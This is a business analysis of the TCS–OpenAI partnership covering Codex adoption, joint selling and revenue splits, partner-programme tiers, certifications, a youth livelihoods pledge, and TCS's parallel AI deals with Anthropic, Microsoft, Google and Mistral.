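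TCS has not published how many engineers use Codex, which projects they use it on, or any effect on speed, cost or defects. Subramanian did not mention Codex when she summarised the OpenAI partnership in April. The best evidence that TCS uses it comes from OpenAI. Twelve days after her summary, OpenAI named TCS among seven integrators that would help sell Codex and wrote that they "are also using Codex internally". That is firmer than February's "intends to use", but OpenAI supplies Codex and was describing seven companies at once. The only executive it quoted about results works for Accenture.

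## Joint industry products and joint selling

TCS is a customer of OpenAI for ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, but two other terms in the Tata release concern TCS's own clients. OpenAI and TCS are to build agents for particular industries. They are also to sell OpenAI's products together to companies in India and abroad, with TCS installing them. Tata Group used the word "solutions" for both terms, but the release puts them under separate headings, and Subramanian also kept them separate when she described TCS's AI partnerships in April.

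TCS and OpenAI could build an industry agent, such as one that checks motor insurance claims, and sell it as a product to twenty insurers with modest changes for each. Joint selling, by contrast, mostly concerns OpenAI's existing products and the work TCS does to make them useful inside a particular company.

| | Industry-specific agents | Joint selling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI brings | Models and tools for building agents | ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and access to its models; its own salespeople |
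| TCS brings | Knowledge of an industry's rules and software; developers | Existing clients; staff who install, secure and run systems |
| The client buys | A nearly finished product for one task | General products, plus a project to fit them into the company |
| TCS can reuse for the next client | Most of the product | Mainly methods and experience |

The release credits OpenAI with agentic technology and TCS with "contextual knowledge of industries". The rest of the table is an inference from how software makers and integrators usually divide such work.

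In the insurance example, OpenAI's model could read a garage's invoice and examine a photograph of the damage, but it would lack the insurer's own rules, such as how to treat a claim if the policy lapsed two days before the accident. TCS staff would have to write down these rules, connect the agent to the policy database and test it on claims that human examiners had already settled. They would also decide which cases the agent must pass to a person.

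OpenAI and TCS would have to agree on who owns the product and who fixes it when the model changes. OpenAI's head of partnerships, Colleen Kapase, said in CRN's *OpenAI Unveils Partner Program, $150M Investment; Channel Chief Sees ‘Massive Opportunity’ Ahead* that major GPT releases were coming out every six weeks. At that rate, TCS would have to retest a claims agent eight or nine times a year, or keep it on an older model for as long as OpenAI offered one. TCS would probably also want the right to sell a version built on another company's model.

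Joint selling can start sooner because the products already exist. OpenAI's *Partner Director, HCL, Wipro & Cognizant*, a job advertisement for a manager to work with three of TCS's competitors, describes the routine. Salespeople from OpenAI and the integrator choose companies to approach and plan together how to win them. They meet executives, track possible deals and review progress every quarter. OpenAI probably works with TCS similarly.

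TCS's main contribution to joint selling is its client list. At the end of March, 1,397 clients each brought in more than $1 million a year, and 66 of them more than $100 million, according to TCS. If one in ten of the 1,397 bought 5,000 ChatGPT Enterprise seats at $20 a month, OpenAI would earn about $168 million a year, compared with $140 million from selling a seat to every TCS employee at the same price. Some of these clients surely buy from OpenAI already, so not all of the $168 million would be new revenue.

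### Who earns what

Neither company has published a revenue split. The best guide is CRN's interview with Kevin Park, OpenAI's partnerships director for Australia and New Zealand, *OpenAI ANZ partnerships director on how they’re using partners to scale*. Park said OpenAI sells ChatGPT Enterprise and access to its models, while partners make money from services around them. OpenAI had started to pilot resale by partners in "some pockets around the world" but had no firm date for extending it. Park was talking about Australia, so applying his account to TCS in the table is an inference.

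| Payment | Who probably earns it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex | OpenAI | Park's account; TCS could earn a reseller's margin if it is in a pilot |
| Usage fees for models inside a client's own software | OpenAI | Park's account |
| Installation and staff training | TCS | Park's account of what partners do |
| Running and maintaining the system | TCS | Inferred from TCS's ordinary business |
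| Sales of a joint industry agent | Unknown | No public terms |

Either company could receive the larger share of a client's spending. Suppose a client buys 10,000 ChatGPT Enterprise seats at $20 per seat a month, and TCS assigns 20 people for six months to install the product and train staff. OpenAI earns $2.4 million a year for as long as the client renews. TCS earns about $510,000 once, based on its average revenue of $51,000 per employee a year. If the client wants to rebuild its claims system around OpenAI's models, TCS might assign 100 people for two years and earn about $10 million, while the models cost the client much less. TCS therefore has more to gain from complicated projects than from helping OpenAI sell seats.

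Each company's earnings from a joint product also depend on who carries the risk. TCS might charge an insurer $2 for each claim the agent handles and pay OpenAI 30 cents of that for the model. On a million claims, OpenAI would receive $300,000 and TCS would keep $1.7 million before its own costs. If difficult claims made the agent use twice as much computing, TCS would owe OpenAI another $300,000 and would have to absorb it unless the contract let it raise the price. Park said the best partners were confident enough to charge for outcomes instead of time, which suggests that OpenAI would like integrators to take this risk.

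The client may also buy through a third company, such as Amazon. OpenAI's models and Codex are available on AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, according to CRN's *OpenAI’s Inaugural Partner Network Is Officially Live; What Partners Need To Know*. Amazon would presumably keep part of the fee on those sales, and TCS would still earn money from the installation.

TCS could lose some older business too. Integrators earn a good deal from installing software made by companies such as Salesforce and ServiceNow. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini to push its Frontier* that investors worry clients will replace such software with agents from OpenAI or Anthropic, or use AI coding tools to write their own software. TCS announced partnerships with both ServiceNow and OpenAI in the March quarter, so it should have work whichever a client chooses, though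 the amount may differ.

### OpenAI's sales channel after February

OpenAI already sold through consultancies and integrators before the Tata deal, and it expanded this channel quickly afterwards. It wanted more business from large companies, which brought in about 40% of its revenue in January. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, expected that share to approach 50% by the end of the year, according to TechInformed. OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, said the consultancies already had deep relationships with the companies OpenAI needed to reach.

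On 23 February, four days after the Tata release, OpenAI announced multi-year agreements with McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Accenture and Capgemini (*Introducing Frontier Alliances*, 2026). Frontier is OpenAI's platform for building, running and supervising agents that work across a company's software. McKinsey and BCG advise executives on where to use agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini also connect Frontier to the client's data and systems. All four are setting up dedicated teams, and OpenAI promised them technical support, information about its product plans and access to its researchers.

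TCS's absence from the Frontier alliances is a little surprising, because it had just agreed to build industry agents with OpenAI, and Frontier is made for building and running agents. OpenAI may have wanted firms with large strategy practices, while TCS is better known for engineering and running systems. TCS can still build the agreed industry agents on OpenAI's models without Frontier, but two direct competitors, Accenture and Capgemini, got a head start with the product.

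In April, OpenAI launched Codex Labs, which sends OpenAI experts to clients to run workshops and help teams use Codex on real problems. Demand was growing faster than OpenAI could serve it, so the company also enlisted seven integrators: Accenture, Capgemini, CGI, Cognizant, Infosys, PwC and TCS. They are to find good uses for Codex at their clients and help those clients move from trials to regular use. By then, more than 4 million developers were using Codex each week, up from 3 million two weeks earlier.

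The Next Web's *OpenAI recruits Cognizant and CGI to take Codex into enterprise software shops* (2026) explains that OpenAI's own salespeople can reach companies with strong engineering teams, which need little help, but large companies with old software or strict regulators need an integrator. Many of these large companies already employ one of the seven integrators. This arrangement suits TCS better than the Frontier programme does, because much of TCS's business is maintaining and replacing old software.

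On 14 June OpenAI announced the OpenAI Partner Network, a general programme for such firms, and committed $150 million to it (OpenAI, 2026). It also set a target of 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026. Channel Dive reports that OpenAI made the announcement at its first partner summit, in San Francisco. The network opened in July.

The $150 million is small for a target of 300,000 consultants. Even if OpenAI spent all of it on training, it would have only $500 for each consultant, enough for a little over two working days at TCS's average revenue per employee. The money also has to cover marketing and part of the cost of client projects, Kapase told CRN. So the integrators will probably bear most of the cost of training, mainly in staff time. The target covers all partners together, but it is equal to about half of TCS's workforce.

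### TCS's Elite tier and award

The Partner Network has three tiers: Select, Advanced and Elite. OpenAI's profile of TCS lists it as an Elite Partner serving clients globally and as the winner of the AI Application Modernization Award from the 2026 partner summit. Application modernisation means updating or replacing old business software, such as a bank's 30-year-old program for calculating interest.

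Kapase described the requirements to CRN in June. A partner first earns a specialisation in an area such as Codex, cybersecurity or agents, then has to pursue deals jointly with OpenAI and complete a certain number of client projects. An Elite partner must also send staff to OpenAI's headquarters for training by OpenAI's forward deployed engineers, and those staff must pass an assessment based on real cases. OpenAI will probably add customer satisfaction to the criteria later. Kapase did not say how many deals or projects each tier requires.

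TCS's tier is the best public evidence that it sells with OpenAI in practice. If OpenAI applied these rules to TCS, TCS has pursued joint deals and completed some installations. But the programme was new when OpenAI sorted its first partners into tiers, and it may have placed some large companies partly on the business it expected from them. Either way, the tier does not show how much TCS has sold.

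The award is weaker evidence. OpenAI presented it about four months after the Tata announcement, and the profile doesn't name a project or result that explains it. Infosys won the Software Modernization at Scale Award at the same summit, according to OpenAI's profile of Infosys. It is hard to tell from the award titles alone what OpenAI thought each company did better.

### Competitors with similar deals

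In June 2025, almost eight months before the Tata announcement, HCLTech (2025) announced a multi-year collaboration with OpenAI and described itself as one of OpenAI's first strategic services partners. It became an Advanced Partner in August 2026. HCLTech (2026) also said it was expanding its "OpenAI Agentic Transformation Studio", which helps clients build and supervise agents, and it sells its own AI products for particular industries. These offerings are close to what TCS and OpenAI said they would build together.

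Infosys agreed in April 2026 to combine Codex and other OpenAI tools with Topaz, its AI platform, and offer them to clients. Infosys operates in more than 60 countries, according to Business Today, so OpenAI gets another route to many of the same markets. In July, OpenAI listed Infosys as an Advanced Partner, one tier below TCS.

Cognizant uses Codex in its own work on client projects and also offers it to clients as a tool, according to The Next Web. In a job advertisement for a partner director, OpenAI describes Cognizant, HCLTech and Wipro as three of its most strategic integrator partnerships.

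Accenture has the broadest relationship of the four. An earlier agreement covered the use of OpenAI's technology in Accenture's consulting and client work. By February Accenture had started giving ChatGPT Enterprise to tens of thousands of its staff. It belongs to both the Frontier and Codex programmes, and OpenAI's *Accenture Federal Services* lists Accenture's US government business as an Elite Partner. TCS, a direct competitor of Accenture, is also in this top tier.

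OpenAI is not relying on TCS alone in India either. Another OpenAI job advertisement, *Partner Director, India*, describes a sales plan centred on AWS, together with a selected group of services companies. TCS is well placed to be one of them, since OpenAI's profile lists AWS among the companies TCS works with, but the group could also include TCS's competitors.

A higher tier may help TCS when a client has no preferred integrator. Large companies usually have one, though, and bringing in another that doesn't know their systems would be expensive. The existing client relationships of TCS, Infosys and the others are likely to matter more than the difference between Elite and Advanced.

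### Named products and customers

The OpenAI post lists several companies in India that already worked with OpenAI: JioHotstar, Eternal, Pine Labs, Cars24, PhonePe, CRED and MakeMyTrip. They include a streaming service, payment companies and a travel site. The post does not connect TCS to their use of OpenAI's products. Internet companies like these tend to have their own software engineers and would need an integrator less than an old bank or insurer.

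The Tata release and OpenAI's profile of TCS name no jointly built product and no client. On its April call, TCS described several AI projects for clients. In one, agents that manage procurement bids helped a large steel company cut the time from order to invoice from 28 days to under 10. TCS named Google as the supplier for its airline project and NVIDIA for a project at an electronics manufacturer, but it linked none of the client projects to OpenAI.

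April was too early to expect many results. Subramanian said TCS's quick AI projects take 12 to 16 weeks, so one that began on the day of the announcement would have finished between mid-May and mid-June. TCS could have presented such a project on its July call, but its executives did not mention OpenAI. A product for a whole industry would take longer because it would have to work for more than one client.

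OpenAI has published customer examples for other partners. Agilent, which makes laboratory instruments, uses AI across its business through a collaboration with OpenAI and BCG. T-Mobile is evaluating customer service technology with OpenAI and Accenture, according to OpenAI. In Australia, a small firm, Pathfindr, helped Virgin Australia and the supermarket chain Coles introduce ChatGPT Enterprise. TCS and OpenAI would both benefit from naming a customer, so the lack of one in these statements is mild evidence that joint selling started slowly. However, TCS may have similar clients that do not want publicity, which is common among banks.

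### TCS's AI revenue

Each quarter, TCS reports annualised AI revenue, which is that quarter's AI revenue multiplied by four. The table also includes an estimate for the September 2025 quarter, based on EconoTimes' report that AI made up 5.1% of sales.

| Quarter ending | Annualised AI revenue | Approximate revenue in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $1.5 billion (estimate) | $380 million |
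| March 2026 | $2.3 billion | $575 million |
| June 2026 | $2.6 billion | $650 million |
| September 2026 | $3.1 billion | $775 million |

The annualised rate rose by about $0.8 billion in the six months to March 2026, when the partnership was at most six weeks old. It rose by about the same amount in the next six months. OpenAI may have contributed to the later rise, but growth did not visibly speed up after the deal.

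These figures would be a poor measure of the partnership even if growth had sped up. They include work with any supplier's models, and TCS also works with OpenAI's competitors. They leave out some work that might involve OpenAI. Subramanian told analysts in April that TCS counts AI projects meant to change a client's business, some modernisation of old software, and agents that handle business processes. TCS does not count the AI it uses to deliver its large outsourcing contracts. If its engineers used Codex to maintain a retailer's software under such a contract, the revenue would probably not appear in the AI figure.

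The figures also exclude most of what OpenAI earns. If a client pays OpenAI directly for 10,000 seats and TCS for the installation, only the installation fee can appear in TCS's accounts. Joint selling could therefore be worth a lot to OpenAI while adding little to TCS's AI revenue.

### What TCS spends on partnerships

Spending on partnerships and client events reduced TCS's margin by 50 basis points, or about $38 million, in the March quarter. This is the only published cost that includes OpenAI. At its 25.3% operating margin for the quarter, TCS would need about $150 million in extra revenue, or about 2% of its quarterly sales, to earn that back. All the partnerships and events could contribute to that revenue. The spending should bring in business over several years, so TCS would not expect to recover it within the quarter.

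Seksaria said the partnership spending was meant to make AI products easier to repeat across clients, sell more to existing clients and get results for them faster. He expected some of the increase in selling and administrative costs to remain. He said TCS's AI and data work brings in more revenue per employee than its traditional business, but he would not give a profit margin for that work because TCS was still making investments that might be temporary.

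## Certifications and the programme for young Indians

Under the partnership's remaining terms, which concern training, TCS is to be the first participant in OpenAI Certifications outside the United States and is to work with the OpenAI Foundation on a programme for young Indians. The OpenAI post also mentions ChatGPT licences for Indian universities, but these do not involve TCS.

| | OpenAI Certifications | Youth programme | ChatGPT Edu licences |
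|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in | The OpenAI post | The Tata release | The OpenAI post |
| Meant for | Professionals | Young people and NGOs in India | Students and staff at particular universities |
| What they get | A course, an assessment and a credential | AI training and technology toolkits | The university version of ChatGPT |
| Number given | None | Better livelihoods for at least one million young people | More than 100,000 licences |
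| TCS's part | Participant | Partner of the OpenAI Foundation | None |

### How a certification works

OpenAI launched its first certification courses in December 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The main one, AI Foundations, takes place entirely inside ChatGPT and teaches skills that apply in most office jobs. ChatGPT explains a topic, sets a practical task and comments on the learner's attempt. For instance, a learner might ask it to summarise a contract and then check the summary for errors.

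The learner then takes an assessment, which may include a role play that the software scores. Anyone who passes receives a digital credential through Credly, which issues such certificates online so that employers can check them. Coursera, the online course company, hosts the material. ETS, the organisation behind the TOEFL English test, advises on standards. AI Foundations is the first step towards the full OpenAI Certification, which requires further courses and a practical project.

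OpenAI began with pilot programmes in the United States at employers including Walmart, John Deere and Accenture. Accenture has its headquarters in Dublin, so "outside the United States" presumably refers to where the learners work.

In mid-2026, the certification app was still available by invitation only, to organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, according to OpenAI's help pages. An administrator has to switch it on, and each employee needs a Coursera account. The certification term may therefore depend on the ChatGPT Enterprise rollout. If TCS has several thousand seats, only that many employees can take the course this way at once, although TCS could pass seats from one group to the next.

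OpenAI does not publish a price and tells interested organisations to contact their account representative. Employees' time may matter more to TCS than the price. OpenAI's free course of the same name takes 60 to 75 minutes. If the certified version takes about as long, 100,000 employees would spend up to 125,000 hours on it, less than 1% of the 14.6 million learning hours TCS reported for a single quarter.

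The free course belongs to OpenAI Academy, the company's public training site, and is open to anyone with a ChatGPT account. Learners answer 10 to 20 questions and need 80% to pass. Those who fail can retry with different questions, and those who pass earn a badge, which OpenAI says is not a certification. A TCS employee who lists "AI Foundations" on a CV could have either the badge or the certification.

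TCS's engineers might get more out of the Academy's three Codex courses, which cover how to check the agent's changes and coordinate several agents at once. The courses take about four and a half hours in total. They are also free, so TCS does not need a partnership to use them.

### What employers might gain

OpenAI's case for the certificates relies on research in which workers with AI skills earn about 50% more than those without. That figure covers AI skills in general and compares different people, and many of those with AI skills are software engineers or data scientists who would earn more anyway. It can't be used to estimate how much a short course will add to an office worker's pay.

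*The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) provides better evidence on online certificates. Athey and Palikot ran an experiment with more than 800,000 people who had finished Coursera courses, mostly in developing countries and without a university degree, and encouraged a randomly chosen group to display their certificates on LinkedIn. A year later, that group was about 6% more likely to report a new job. Displaying a certificate therefore seems to help a little, at least for people with few other qualifications. The experiment did not test whether taking a course helped, because everyone in it had already finished one.

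Ashutosh Gupta, Coursera's head for India and Asia Pacific, says short credentials improve professionals' hiring prospects, according to Business Standard's *AI course sign-ups remain high, micro-credentials gain traction* (2026). Coursera sells such credentials, so his claim adds little to the evidence from the experiment.

TCS employees already have jobs, and their managers can see their work, so a certificate is probably more useful to TCS when it bids for a contract and wants to show a client how many trained people it has. It may also help TCS's standing with OpenAI, which wants its partners to have 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026. For that purpose, it matters more that the certificate is recognisable than that it is difficult to earn.

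By early December 2026, neither company had published how many TCS employees had enrolled or passed. The clearest count of people finishing an OpenAI course in India is in *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026), which reports that more than 350 educators at one school, Delhi Public School Bangalore North, completed ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers.

OpenAI also has other channels for its training in India. In October it agreed to put Academy material on iGOT Karmayogi, the government's learning platform for civil servants, according to Odisha Diary's *Karmayogi Bharat and OpenAI Collaborate to Advance Future-Ready Capacity Building* (2026). Worldwide, more than 4 million people had engaged with Academy content by September (*OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program*, 2026). TCS has no announced role in the iGOT agreement or the Academy.

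### The university licences

ChatGPT Edu is the version of ChatGPT for universities, with central administration much like ChatGPT Enterprise's. The institutions named in the OpenAI post include the Indian Institute of Management (IIM) Ahmedabad, the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi and Manipal Academy of Higher Education.

Some of these agreements are firmer than others. IIM Ahmedabad is to introduce ChatGPT Edu across its campus, while the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi will only "explore" doing so, according to CIO and Leader's *OpenAI Teams Up with India’s Leading Universities to Build AI-Ready Talent*. The OpenAI post does not list the Delhi institute as a licence partner. IIM Ahmedabad and Manipal are also to offer OpenAI certifications, so TCS is not the only Indian organisation planning to use them.

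In September Raghav Gupta, OpenAI's head of education for India, still put the number of licences at more than 100,000, although the list of institutions now included IIM Indore and DIT University. He told Dhruvaraj that it was too early to judge the effect on learning. Like the ChatGPT Enterprise figures, the licence figure measures access rather than regular use.

The 100,000 licences are also separate from the half a million or so ChatGPT licences that OpenAI said in August 2025 it would distribute in India within six months. Neither figure can be meaningfully added to the youth programme's one million, which is a number of livelihoods, not licences.

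### One million livelihoods

The youth programme aims to improve the livelihoods of at least one million young Indians, the largest number in any of the partnership's training terms. It is also the training term with the least detail.

Several reports turned this into a training target. According to Finology's *TCS OpenAI Partnership 2026*, the partners will train at least one million young Indians, and The American Bazaar describes training programmes "aimed at one million Indian youth". Verdict's phrase "improved employment opportunities" is closer to the original meaning. Deccan Herald's *TCS, Tata Group partner with OpenAI to build AI infra* (2026) kept that meaning, referring to the livelihoods of 10 lakh (one million) people.

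A company can train a million people with a free one-hour course and count them from its own records. But to improve a million livelihoods, it has to leave that many people with more income, steadier work or a better job than they would otherwise have had.

*How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (McKenzie, 2017) reviews experiments with vocational training, in which only two or three of every 100 people offered a course found a job they would not have found anyway. At that rate, training a million people would put about 23,000 more of them in work, and a million extra jobs would require courses for more than 40 million people. Counting only new jobs is a little harsh, because a livelihood can also improve without one, for example if a shopkeeper uses ChatGPT to manage stock and loses less of it.

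To show that the programme worked, TCS and the Foundation would need to define "livelihood" and record participants' work and income before the training starts. They would have to ask again, probably at least a year after the training, and compare the answers with those of similar people who did not take part. Suppose they train 100,000 unemployed people and 30,000 have jobs a year later. If 27,000 people in a similar untrained group of the same size have jobs by then, the training helped about 3,000 people find work.

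Neither announcement mentions any of this. DataCentreNews UK noted at the time that the companies had not explained how they would measure the target. The Tata release also gives no budget, deadline, age range or starting place.

OpenAI has been more specific about smaller programmes. In November 2026 it gave £1 million to the King's Trust, a British youth charity, to help up to 25,000 young people build AI skills over 18 months, with priority for those not in work or education. In September OpenAI and Grab, a delivery and ride-hailing company, promised to train 30,000 of Grab's drivers, couriers and merchants in Southeast Asia within two years, and listed the countries in order. Both goals are for the number of people helped to learn, which is much easier to achieve than better livelihoods. The lack of similar detail about the Indian programme suggests that it was at an early stage when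 TCS announced it.

Money need not be the main obstacle. The British donation comes to £40 per person, so a million people would cost £40 million at the same rate. The OpenAI Foundation could afford this, as it planned to invest at least $1 billion within a year in areas that include "jobs and economic impact", according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Costs in India would probably be lower, though £40 would not pay for much individual help in finding work.

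Training people at scale looks harder. TCS said in August 2025 that its own Youth Employment Program had trained 185,000 young people over 15 years. At that rate, about 12,300 a year, it would take about 81 years to train a million. Online courses can grow much faster than classes, but it is harder to keep their students to the end and introduce them to employers.

### Evidence from Indian training schemes

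India has tried mass skills training before. Its largest short-course scheme, Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana, began in 2015 and has trained more than 10 million people. In December 2025 the national auditor reported that about 41% of the certified candidates it examined had found a placement. The auditor also found that most participants' records lacked valid bank details, which casts doubt on the scheme's data. Even if the 41% figure is accurate, there is no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have found work without the course.

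Experiments give more reliable answers but cover fewer people. *Learning and Earning* (Maitra and Mani, 2017) studied a six-month tailoring course for women from poor households in Delhi. Women offered a place were 6 percentage points more likely to be employed than those not offered one, and earned about 150% more per month. The gains were still there after 18 months. The course was a clear success, although the earnings figure is so high partly because few women in the comparison group had paid work.

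The larger schemes have trouble keeping people in jobs. *Can Information about Jobs Improve the Effectiveness of Vocational Training?* (Chakravorty, Arulampalam, Bhatiya and colleagues, 2024) examines a government programme that trains rural young people and places them in jobs, often far from home. The researchers held two sessions to give some trainees realistic information about the pay and conditions to expect, and those trainees were roughly a sixth more likely to stay in the jobs they got. This result is useful to TCS and the Foundation because the sessions cost very little.

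The tailoring course lasted months and taught a trade that women could practise from home. A short introduction to ChatGPT is a much smaller intervention and probably wouldn't have a similar effect on its own. But someone who already has work can start using AI the same day, without waiting to be hired. None of these studies tested AI training, so they can't predict the results of the Indian programme, but they do give a reason to measure them.

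### The toolkits and progress by December

The toolkits for NGOs might reach more people than the courses. The Tata release does not describe them, but they could contain templates, instructions and perhaps a ready-made chatbot that an NGO can adapt. Haqdarshak, an Indian organisation, helps people find and use government welfare schemes. Storyboard18 reports that India has nearly 20,000 such schemes and that they change often. If a toolkit helped an organisation like this find a scholarship or business loan for a young person, it could improve their livelihood even if they had no AI training.

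Before the Tata deal, OpenAI and two Indian organisations held an event for non-profits that featured Haqdarshak as an example. OpenAI had also awarded 11 Indian non-profits a total of $150,000 in credits for its models, according to siliconindia's *OpenAI Expands AI for Impact Initiative to India*. OpenAI therefore already knew some suitable NGOs when it announced the programme with TCS, but these earlier projects are not results of the partnership.

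The Foundation's later grants do not show progress in India either. In October it gave $50 million to 163 non-profits, all in the United States (*OpenAI Foundation's Supporting Communities*, 2026). Makanju writes in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* that the Foundation has also started a programme for civil society, beginning with $100 million for health.

TCS iON, a TCS unit that runs online learning and large examinations across India, could deliver the courses, enrol and test students, and keep records of who passed. Neither February announcement mentions the unit, although it has a role in TCS's agreement with Anthropic.

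By early December 2026, almost ten months after the announcement, TCS and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a course, a toolkit, the name of a participating NGO or the number of young people reached. The programme had no deadline, and they may have been designing it or testing it on a small scale.

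## TCS's agreements with OpenAI's competitors

Between October 2025 and June 2026, TCS announced AI agreements with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Anthropic as well as with OpenAI. TCS could use or recommend products from any of the other four in place of OpenAI's. It also announced partnerships with Cisco, ServiceNow and GitLab in the six days after the Tata release. TCS does not publish how its $3.1 billion of annualised AI revenue divides among suppliers, so OpenAI's share is unknown, but the terms of the other agreements show how much competition OpenAI faces inside TCS.

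### The Anthropic agreement

On 11 June 2026 TCS and Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, announced a partnership with most of the same parts as OpenAI's. TCS said it would give Claude to 50,000 employees in engineering, finance, legal, marketing and sales. That is about 8% of its workforce. Anthropic gave the same number, whereas Tata's and OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT had differed widely from each other. On its July call, TCS listed "50,000 licenses" among what it gets from the partnership, but did not say how many employees had received one.

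TCS also gets early access to new Claude models, which gives it more time to retest its agents before clients switch to them. Neither February announcement includes early access to OpenAI's models for TCS.

TCS is setting up a separate business unit for Claude, with consultants, engineers and industry specialists. Such a unit usually has its own managers and sales targets, so someone at TCS will have a personal reason to recommend Claude. TCS also has a head of Google business. It may well have a similar team for OpenAI, though neither February announcement mentions one.

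TCS and Anthropic have agreed to sell jointly to clients in finance, healthcare, telecoms, aviation and public services, among others, with an emphasis on closely regulated industries. They have been more specific than TCS and OpenAI about what they will sell. Anthropic's examples are claims processing for insurers and lending advice for banks. If TCS and OpenAI also built a claims agent, TCS would have two competing products for the same insurers, unless it made one product that worked with either model.

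Diligenta, a TCS subsidiary that administers life insurance and pensions for more than 22 million customers in Britain, is to use Claude agents to improve customer service. TCS runs these processes itself, so it could measure the results and show them to other insurers. Anthropic describes this and its other examples as "already underway", but then says what each TCS business "will" do, so it is unclear whether Diligenta's customers were dealing with Claude by June.

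Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, competes directly with Codex. TCS teams that make products for banks and insurers are to use Claude Code for software engineering and IT operations. This is awkward for OpenAI, because these products presumably include BaNCS, one of the easiest places for TCS to introduce Codex. TCS did not say that Claude Code would be the teams' only tool, so they may use Codex too. Other TCS engineers will write Claude Code add-ons for particular tasks, starting with insurance claims and lending.

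Under the OpenAI agreement, TCS staff are to take OpenAI's certification courses, while under the Anthropic agreement, TCS iON is to teach and certify other people on Claude. TCS iON already conducts more than 75 million assessments a year across 1,500 Indian cities. In June, Chandrasekaran made much the same promise to India's youth about Anthropic as he had about OpenAI in February.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and OpenAI's indirect share

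Of the AI deployments at TCS with published counts, Microsoft's is the largest. In June Microsoft (2026) announced that TCS had more than 100,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, up from about 50,000 in December 2025. TCS probably added some of these licences after the OpenAI deal, which suggests that it did not see ChatGPT as a replacement for Copilot.

Nevertheless, OpenAI's models probably handle some of the TCS employees' Copilot requests, but there is no public figure for how many. Microsoft launched Copilot in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4 and since September 2025 has also offered Anthropic's models in parts of the product. Microsoft's June announcement does not name the models that serve TCS.

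Even if OpenAI's models handled most of the requests made through Microsoft, this would be worth less to OpenAI than the same amount of use in ChatGPT Enterprise, because Microsoft sets the price, deals with the customer and decides which models to offer. Microsoft could move requests to another company's model, and many employees would not notice.

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, raises the same difficulty. Microsoft (2025) said in December that the tool was helping TCS's internal technology and operations teams generate code. Programmers using GitHub Copilot can choose models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so a TCS programmer might use an OpenAI model there without opening Codex.

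### Google and Mistral

TCS's work with Google is older and has already produced more for clients to buy. In October 2025 TCS adopted Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for building and running agents, for its own workforce. It did not say how many employees would get it. By April 2026 TCS had built more than 3,000 agents on the platform and launched four products with Google Cloud, including one for factories and one for cybersecurity teams. It also had seven centres where clients can test ideas with Google's models, and planned to have more than ten by the end of 2026. TCS opened one in Kolkata in July.

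The Google partnership also has named customers. According to TCS, CME Group, which runs derivatives exchanges, modernised old code 20% faster with Google's coding assistant, Gemini Code Assist. TCS has published nothing similar for Codex. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since TCS and Google had worked together for years.

In May 2026 TCS became the first global systems integrator for Mistral Forge, a system from the French AI company Mistral that companies use to build AI models from their own data. A bank could use it to build a model trained on information about its products and rules. TCS will set up a specialist team, called a centre of excellence, to train staff and build products, and will get early access to Mistral's test models. The two companies will start with finance, manufacturing, healthcare and the public sector. They did not announce any licences for TCS employees.

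### The five agreements compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats stated | "Several thousand" (Tata) or "hundreds of thousands" (OpenAI), both planned | 50,000 licences; rollout planned | More than 100,000 licences in place | None | None |
| Coding tool | Codex | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot | Gemini Code Assist, at a client | None stated |
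| Joint products | Industry agents planned, none named | Claims processing and lending advice planned | None stated | Four launched | Custom models planned |
| Joint selling | Yes | Yes | None stated | Yes, partly through the client centres | Yes, for Forge |
| Training | TCS staff take certifications; youth programme planned | TCS iON to teach and certify | Support for a TCS hackathon | Google Cloud certifications for TCS staff | Planned at the centre of excellence |
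| Infrastructure | OpenAI to rent 100 megawatts from HyperVault | None stated | None stated | TCS uses Google's cloud | None stated |

"None stated" refers only to these announcements. For example, TCS helps clients install Microsoft's software, but the Copilot announcements are about TCS as a customer.

The seat counts measure different things. Microsoft's 100,000 are licences TCS already had in June, Anthropic's 50,000 are licences TCS planned to hand out, and OpenAI's "hundreds of thousands" are part of a plan lasting several years. If OpenAI's figure is taken as 200,000, the three would total 350,000, or 59% of TCS's workforce, but more than half of that total would come from OpenAI's plan. Some engineers might also hold all three licences and be counted three times.

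Other large numbers do not count licences. Google's 3,000 agents are pieces of software, and some may serve only a small team. The hackathon that Microsoft supported had more than 281,000 participants, almost half of TCS's workforce, but not all of them necessarily had Copilot licences. Analytics India Magazine reported in December that TCS had equipped "tens of thousands" of staff with Microsoft's AI products, which is a better guide to the scale of the deployment at that time.

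### Why an integrator wants several suppliers

TCS's clients choose different models, and TCS wants to work for all of them. If it knew only OpenAI's products, it would be poorly placed to win a project at a bank that had already chosen Claude or Gemini. TCS's competitors reason similarly. Infosys's chief executive, Salil Parekh, describes his company as working with makers of both open and closed models, as Gandharv (2026) reports in *Infosys Q2 Earnings*. (Clients can run an open model on their own computers, whereas they can use a closed one only through a service its maker has approved.)

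Price is another reason. On the July call, an analyst said that many clients were spending more on AI usage than they had budgeted. Krithivasan replied that companies would use older models for some requests and newer ones for others, and that managing the cost would become important. Suppose a retailer sends a million customer questions a month to a powerful model at 2 cents each, or $20,000 in total. If a smaller model can answer 80% of them at 0.2 cents each, the bill falls to $5,600. TCS can charge for working out which questions to send to which model. OpenAI sells smaller models too, so it could keep the whole account, but TCS can bargain harder for a client if it can install a competitor's model.

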